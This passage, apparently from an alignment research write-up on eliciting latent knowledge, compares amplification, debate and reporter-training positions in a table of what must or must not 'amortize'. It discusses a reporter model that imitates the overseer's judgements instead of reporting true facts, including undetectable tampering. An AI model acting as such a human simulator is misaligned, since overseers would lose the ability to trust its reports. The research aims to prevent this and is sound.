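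This is a good answer to the charge, but the debate still depends on an honest reporter for its facts. A better judge can therefore help amplification with questions of value, but someone still has to solve the original problem for questions of fact.

### What each position assumes about amortization

Both hopes depend on whether training replaces some of the overseer's reasoning with a shortcut, but they concern different parts of that reasoning and different questions.

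| Position | What must amortize | What must resist amortization | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification alone | The overseer's answers | Nothing | All the questions and subquestions that X will face |
| Expense defence alone | Nothing beyond what the predictor has already worked out | Any simulation accurate enough to beat translation | The reporter's training questions |
| Truth is the shortcut | The overseer's correct answers, through knowledge of the facts | The overseer's mistakes, and any faster route to its correct answers | Everywhere developers use the distilled model or the reporter |
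| Selected questions | The overseer's answers to ordinary questions | The overseer's answers to a small, carefully chosen set | Ordinary questions for X, selected ones for the reporter |
| Honesty as a useful step | Any part of the overseer's reasoning | Enough of it that the best reporter still has to translate | Some of the reporter's training questions |
| Keeping the reporter from modelling the overseer | The overseer's answers, for X | The same answers, for a reporter with less information | Inside the reporter, including any parts it shares with X |
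| Accepting a human simulator | The judgement of an overseer that knows all that the model knows | Nothing | All questions, including those about tampering that no unaided person could detect |
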